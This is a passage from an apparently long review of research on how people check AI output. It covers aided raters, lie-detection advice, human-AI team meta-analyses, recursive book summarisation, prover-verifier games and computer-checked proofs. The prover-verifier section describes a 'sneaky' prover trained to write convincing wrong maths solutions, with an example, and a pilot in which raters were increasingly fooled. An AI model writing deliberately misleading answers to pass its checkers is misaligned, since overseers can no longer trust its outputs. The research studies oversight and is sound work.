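The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held for other sentences, the full display would give higher accuracy than quotations alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, accepting the AI's verdict would beat both, so the more persuasive full display would be the best choice only between those two rates. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that some other displays beat quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident, but the AI alone was better still.

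Bonus pay did not stop raters who saw the full display from relying on it too much. Raters in some groups could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. Among raters without AI help, this raised accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61% to 67%.

### Giving people only the doubtful cases

The AI was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of unaided people was right on 80.6%. Relying on people's verdicts for every sentence would therefore have been less accurate than relying on the AI's. Instead, Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used people's verdicts on the other 280 sentences.

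| Method | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people on doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw quotations on doubtful sentences | 91.3% |

Unlike GPT-5-mini in Xu and colleagues' study, this AI gave low confidence to sentences that people could often judge correctly. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time without aids and 84.5% with quotations. Routing alone added about 30 correct verdicts in 1,918. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, so it might work slightly less well on new ones.

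The quotations may not account for all of the further gain to 91.3%. The unaided ratings came from the first round, while the group with quotations was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, practised, unaided raters brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

By then, raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence along with its evidence significantly lowered accuracy. An aid tested only on beginners may therefore fail to help raters who do the job every day, or may make them less accurate.

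### Advice on who is lying

People sometimes rely on an AI too little. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as operations and car accidents were true. Half were lies. With each account, participants saw a judgement and a confidence level that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had invented. The judgements were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

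Participants marked their verdicts on a scale from certain lie to certain truth. The researchers scored these with AUC, the chance that a participant finds a randomly chosen lie more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

| AI adviser | AUC of the AI alone | AUC of people with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.57 |

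People who saw the accurate AI's advice would have done much better if they had accepted it. With the weak AI, the difference between 0.57 and 0.54 could be due to chance.

The experiment had no unaided group, but Bond and DePaulo's averages for unaided lie detection correspond to an AUC of about 0.56. By that rough comparison, the accurate AI helped people a lot and the weak one hardly helped at all.

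Participants were particularly reluctant to accept accusations. When the AI called an account a lie, they moved its rating an average of 19 points towards truth on a 100-point scale. When it called an account true, they moved the rating only 5 points towards a lie. They also moved further from accusations the AI made more confidently. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random, so a confident accusation was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. The same habit would harm raters' accuracy more with a real AI that was more likely to be right when it was more confident.

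Truth bias probably explains part of this reluctance, and Loconte and colleagues also point to the social consequences of calling someone a liar. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies followed its advice less closely.

### Teaching experts who scored the work first

The 12 experts in *EduPanel* had an advantage over most of these raters because they judged each teaching video before seeing the AI's assessment. They scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and could revise their scores after reading the AI's scores and reasons. Some of the AI's scores were planted mistakes, off by at least two points on a five-point scale.

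The experts' ratings of their agreement with the AI separated planted errors from correct scores with an AUC of 0.77. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of the most extreme errors, which were four points off.

On the scores the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. Part of that improvement may come from rating the videos a second time, which no group did without the AI. The person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. The improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against references based only on the experts' first ratings.

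Whether the experts should have deferred to the AI also depends on the reference used. The AI's average error was 0.55 against the reference that drew on its comments, compared with 0.73 for the experts. Against the consensus of the experts' first ratings, its error was 0.85, about the same as a typical expert working alone. But a consensus can be wrong too. In a video on cell division, the narrator put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI flagged this error, which all 12 experts had missed.

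### When people improve on the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

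The average combines two opposite results. When people did better than the AI, people and the AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Both patterns appeared in one cited set of experiments, which used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
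|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This fits most of the experiments above. People improved on the AI when they knew facts that it didn't, could check its answer against a story, or judged only the sentences where it was weak. When they knew little about the subject and couldn't easily check the answer, as with Recchia and colleagues' questions on law and surgery, the aid mostly moved them towards the AI's answer. That raised their accuracy because the AI was usually right, but accepting all its answers would have been at least as accurate and much quicker.

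Comparing the combination with "the better of the two" is slightly unfair to the combination, because the better one is identified only after the experiment and may have scored higher partly by luck. That could matter when people and the AI are about equally good, but it can't explain a gap as large as the one found when the AI was clearly better.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Combining them worked better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

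Explanations made no significant difference in the earlier review, but in the newer one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't show that explanations help people catch mistakes, because a persuasive explanation from an AI that is usually right would also raise average accuracy. The full display raised accuracy in this way for Jain and colleagues' raters when the AI was right. Most experiments can't show whether people would have done better to defer to the AI, because only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer review came with a score for the AI working alone.

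## Making the work easier to check

Critiques, debates and AI answers all give the rater advice about the same piece of work. Developers can instead change the work by splitting it into short parts, training the model to write answers that are easier to check, or requiring a proof that a computer can verify. People then have less to check, but they depend more on how someone split or stated the task.

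### Summarising a book in sections

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Raters took more than 12 hours on average to read one, so the researchers divided the job:

1. A program cut the book into about 200 sections of roughly 600 tokens each.
2. The model summarised each section in at most 128 tokens. It also saw summaries of earlier sections, for context.
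3. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarised the result.
4. The merging continued, usually for three rounds in all, until one summary covered the book.

Raters trained the model at every level by writing summaries or choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text it condensed, which consisted of other summaries at every level above the first. Reading a section took about 2.5 minutes, and comparing two summaries of it took another 1.5. Reading and summarising a whole book took over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

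The time saved comes mostly from sampling. At four minutes each, 200 sections take over 13 hours, so checking every section of one book is no quicker than reading it. But a developer training a model needs verdicts on only a sample of sections from many books. Several people can also share the work, and anyone who doubts a fact in the final summary can trace it back to the original passage.

Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. The readers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which of the model's summaries were better. The study shows that raters can train a model on short texts, but it doesn't show how many mistakes they catch, because the researchers planted no errors.

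### When the parts are right and the whole is wrong

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. A rater who saw only the same passage could easily approve the summary.

Every section summary can be acceptable and the final summary can still miss the point of the book, because some information doesn't belong to any one section. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and a character's growing resentment may show only in details too small for any chapter summary.

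Errors also build up across steps. Summaries of whole books received much lower ratings than the individual steps did. If each step distorts 5% of the claims it passes on, about 19% of the claims in the final summary would be distorted, because a claim has usually been through four steps by then. A rater checking any one step would see an error rate of only 5%.

Judging also became harder at the higher levels, as raters agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Wu and colleagues would have liked raters to consult the original text at these levels, but their models couldn't take in enough text at once. They also suggest that a model could learn where to split a task. The risk is that the model leaves out the main question, as GPT-5-mini did when it split possibly deceptive conversations into subtasks that didn't cover deception.

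### Correct answers that people can't follow

A model can also learn to write answers that are easier to check as a whole. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They rewarded a GPT-4-family model only for answering school maths problems correctly. It got more of them right, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible.

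In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 people judged solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Half the solutions each person saw were correct, so guessing would score 50%. Raters could reliably judge the starting model's solutions, but they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's. Some of those extra errors may have occurred because the solutions were too long to read in 45 seconds.

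### A game between two models

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy uses a strong model, the prover, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its training compute. The verifier stands in for a person who is less capable than the AI. Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score solutions, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. When helpful, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. When sneaky, it earns one for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
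3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, so the same trick is less likely to work in the next round.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and gave the father's age as 75. Every other step was correct, so a hurried reader could miss the error.

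As the rounds went on, raters judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end they did about as well as they had on the starting model's solutions, so the game avoided the loss of clarity.

| Model | Problems solved | Raters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | About 40% | High |
| Rewarded only for right answers | 80% | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Helpful prover after the game | 60% | About the same as for the starting model |

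*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the 60% and 80% figures. OpenAI reports that the game produced half the improvement that training on right answers alone did, which implies a starting accuracy of about 40%. Training for clearer solutions therefore led to 20 fewer correct answers in every 100 than training on right answers alone.

The human result is based on 15,983 judgements of a balanced set of correct and incorrect solutions, so raters couldn't have improved their accuracy just by approving more of them. However, the researchers don't report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. They also left out four raters who did no better than chance, which makes accuracy look slightly higher throughout. They seem to have labelled solutions by the final answer while asking raters to judge the reasoning. If so, a rater who rejected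 a right answer because of bad reasoning would have been marked wrong.

In a pilot with only 10 raters, the raters became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions as training continued. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the scores. If the result holds, the game also produces a model that is better at fooling people, and developers would need to be sure that the model they release is playing the helpful role.

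The same pilot also tested a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, which is much like training on human approval. Raters' accuracy didn't change significantly.

The size of the verifier also matters. When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and one solution filled its opening with phrases about defining "useful concepts". A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. A more serious limitation is that the game needs problems with known answers, where developers need human raters least. It would help elsewhere only if the clearer writing carried over to questions without known answers, which the experiment didn't test.

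### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee built such a system by training a solver only to get right answers, then training a translator to present the solver's answer in a form that a small verifier could check.

The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9%. A model trained with a version of the original game scored 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. These were small, older models. Kim and Lee note that the original game may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its solution.

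They found the translations shorter and better structured but didn't test them on people. Testing on people matters because 43% of the solver's answers were wrong, and the translator has to present those too. Under the published reward formula, a translation of a wrong answer gets a higher reward if the verifier rates it more convincing than average. The verifier is supposed to learn to reject such translations, but if it fails, the translator could make wrong answers look better.

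Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025) argues that the form of the game Kirchner and colleagues used has important theoretical limitations. Many guarantees in this field assume that whoever checks an answer makes no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead allows for a person who makes mistakes even when told exactly what to check.

### How often experts misjudge AI proofs

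Mathematical proofs are a good test of whether clear, step-by-step reasoning is enough for people to check work accurately. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) had 13 people judge 5,062 proofs by six AI models, mostly of school-level competition problems. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They could see an official solution if one existed, decline to judge proofs they found too convoluted and, after the first few hundred, read an AI's list of possible gaps. They accepted about 43% of the proofs.

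Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If they made mistakes independently and equally often on good and bad proofs, each was wrong about 5% of the time. But most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If all of them arose this way, each judge wrongly approved about 8% of the flawed proofs and wrongly rejected none of the sound ones. The real wrong approval rate is probably higher, because an error that both judges missed would not show up as a disagreement.

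*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) gives a rough split between the two kinds of mistake. It compared a human grader's verdicts with those of a panel of three AI judges, which passed a proof only if all three judges did. The panel disagreed with the human on 121 of 1,000 proofs. Another model, GPT-5.5, rechecked 40 of these without knowing which verdict was the human's.

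| Disagreement | Proofs | Rechecked | GPT-5.5 backed the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges passed, human failed | 45 | 25 | 15 |
| AI judges failed, human passed | 76 | 15 | 7 |

If GPT-5.5 was always right and the sample was typical, the human graders wrongly accepted about 41 of the 1,000 proofs and wrongly rejected about 18, an error rate of roughly 6%. This is close to the 5% from the olympiad judges, but it depends on one AI's grading of 40 proofs. Many of the 45 cases in the first row arose because the AI judges' grading scale didn't include the 4 or 5 out of 7 that the human had given.

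Graders of students' work make similar mistakes. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of 86.67% of solutions. When they disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error.

AI graders vary more. GPT-5 matched the olympiad judges' verdicts 90.8% of the time, about as often as the judges matched each other. But one AI grader in *QEDBENCH* (2026) approved nearly three quarters of flawed university-level proofs, and others rejected valid proofs for leaving out steps that human experts take for granted. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an AI grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with human experts' at 0.93 or higher, but averages can agree even when the grader and the experts disagree about individual proofs.

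These experts' accuracy is far above chance, and their task is much easier to define than judging a summary or a conversation. But a 5% error rate is still a problem for a long proof in which one bad step ruins the result. The mathematician Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof of one theorem and still had small doubts about it afterwards, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). In 2020 he challenged others to have a computer check it.

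### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical theorems and every step of their proofs. A small program checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on whether anyone can follow it. If the checker has no bugs, an accepted proof establishes the statement exactly as written.

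People still have to judge whether that statement matches what they meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, although 2 − 3 is −1 in ordinary arithmetic. A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its conditions. A reader has to look for such mistakes in the statement and its definitions, and check that the proof doesn't rely on extra axioms.

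The benefit is greatest when the statement is short and the proof is long. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days, largely on its own. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Claude's has about 13 million lines, which would take 150 days to read at one line per second without a break.

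Nobody has to read the proof to accept the result, because the theorem's statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Understanding the proof would be harder, because most of it is machine-written and Anthropic acknowledges in its technical report that it isn't yet in a form that Lean's main mathematical library would accept. People would have more definitions to check if the theorem were about newer or more abstract objects.

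### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Software needs the same kind of statement, called a specification, but a program rarely comes with one as clear as Fermat's. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that took specifications from developers' existing fuzz tests, which run part of a program on many varied inputs to see whether any make it crash. The researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements that no input below a certain size would cause a crash, and Claude proved the statements.

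The proofs cover 239 tests in 123 open-source libraries. They total about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let some inputs overrun the program's memory. Smith (2026) points out in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that this kind of verification had been too expensive for almost everyone.

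For the property they cover, these proofs are much stronger evidence than a code review, in which experienced developers missed many planted vulnerabilities. But the property is narrow, and an image library that turned every photograph black without crashing could pass. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees hold for inputs under 64 MB, at the tested entry points, within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib follows its published standard. This is closer to proving that a program does its job, but someone still has to confirm that the formal version of the standard matches the English one.

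AI can also write specifications, but judging them isn't mechanical. In one evaluation that ScienceToStartup summarises, Claude's specifications were arguably valid for 98.8% of problems, but they also passed the benchmark's stricter scoring for only 81.3%. For the 17.5% where the specification was arguably valid but failed the stricter scoring, a person would have to decide whether it described the task.

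Theorem's *lf-lean* proposes to reduce this work by having people write a single rule that generates the specification for every task of a given kind, such as translating proofs from Rocq to Lean. Human effort then stays the same however much the AI produces. But getting the rule right matters more, because a mistake in it could affect every specification it generates.

### Where the difficulty goes

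| Method | What people check | What they must get right beforehand | Measured effect on raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller parts | Short summaries against short texts | How to split the task | Much less time per judgement; accuracy not measured |
| Training for checkable answers | A whole answer, written more clearly | Known answers to train on | Accuracy about the same as for the starting model |
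| Formal proof | The statement and its definitions | How to state the task | Not measured, but nobody has to check the steps |

Formal proof simplifies human checking more than any other aid, provided that the goal is easier for people to state than for the AI to achieve. Fermat's Last Theorem and "this program never crashes" meet that condition. Raters also need help with claims such as "this summary leaves out nothing important" and "this tutor isn't manipulating the student", but those have no comparable formal statement.

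Splitting a task into parts works on a wider range of material than formal proof does, but its errors are harder to notice. A misstated theorem is on the page for someone to read, but when a split separates two facts that matter only together, no rater sees both. Making answers clearer avoids this problem because the rater still judges the whole answer, but it leaves the rater with most of the work.

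In formal proof, the remaining human job is to judge whether a formal statement matches what someone meant. This is also a rating task, and raters can approve statements that don't match. None of these projects measured how often that happens. Experimenters could do so by altering definitions or adding impossible conditions to formal statements and counting how many of these changes mathematicians and programmers catch.
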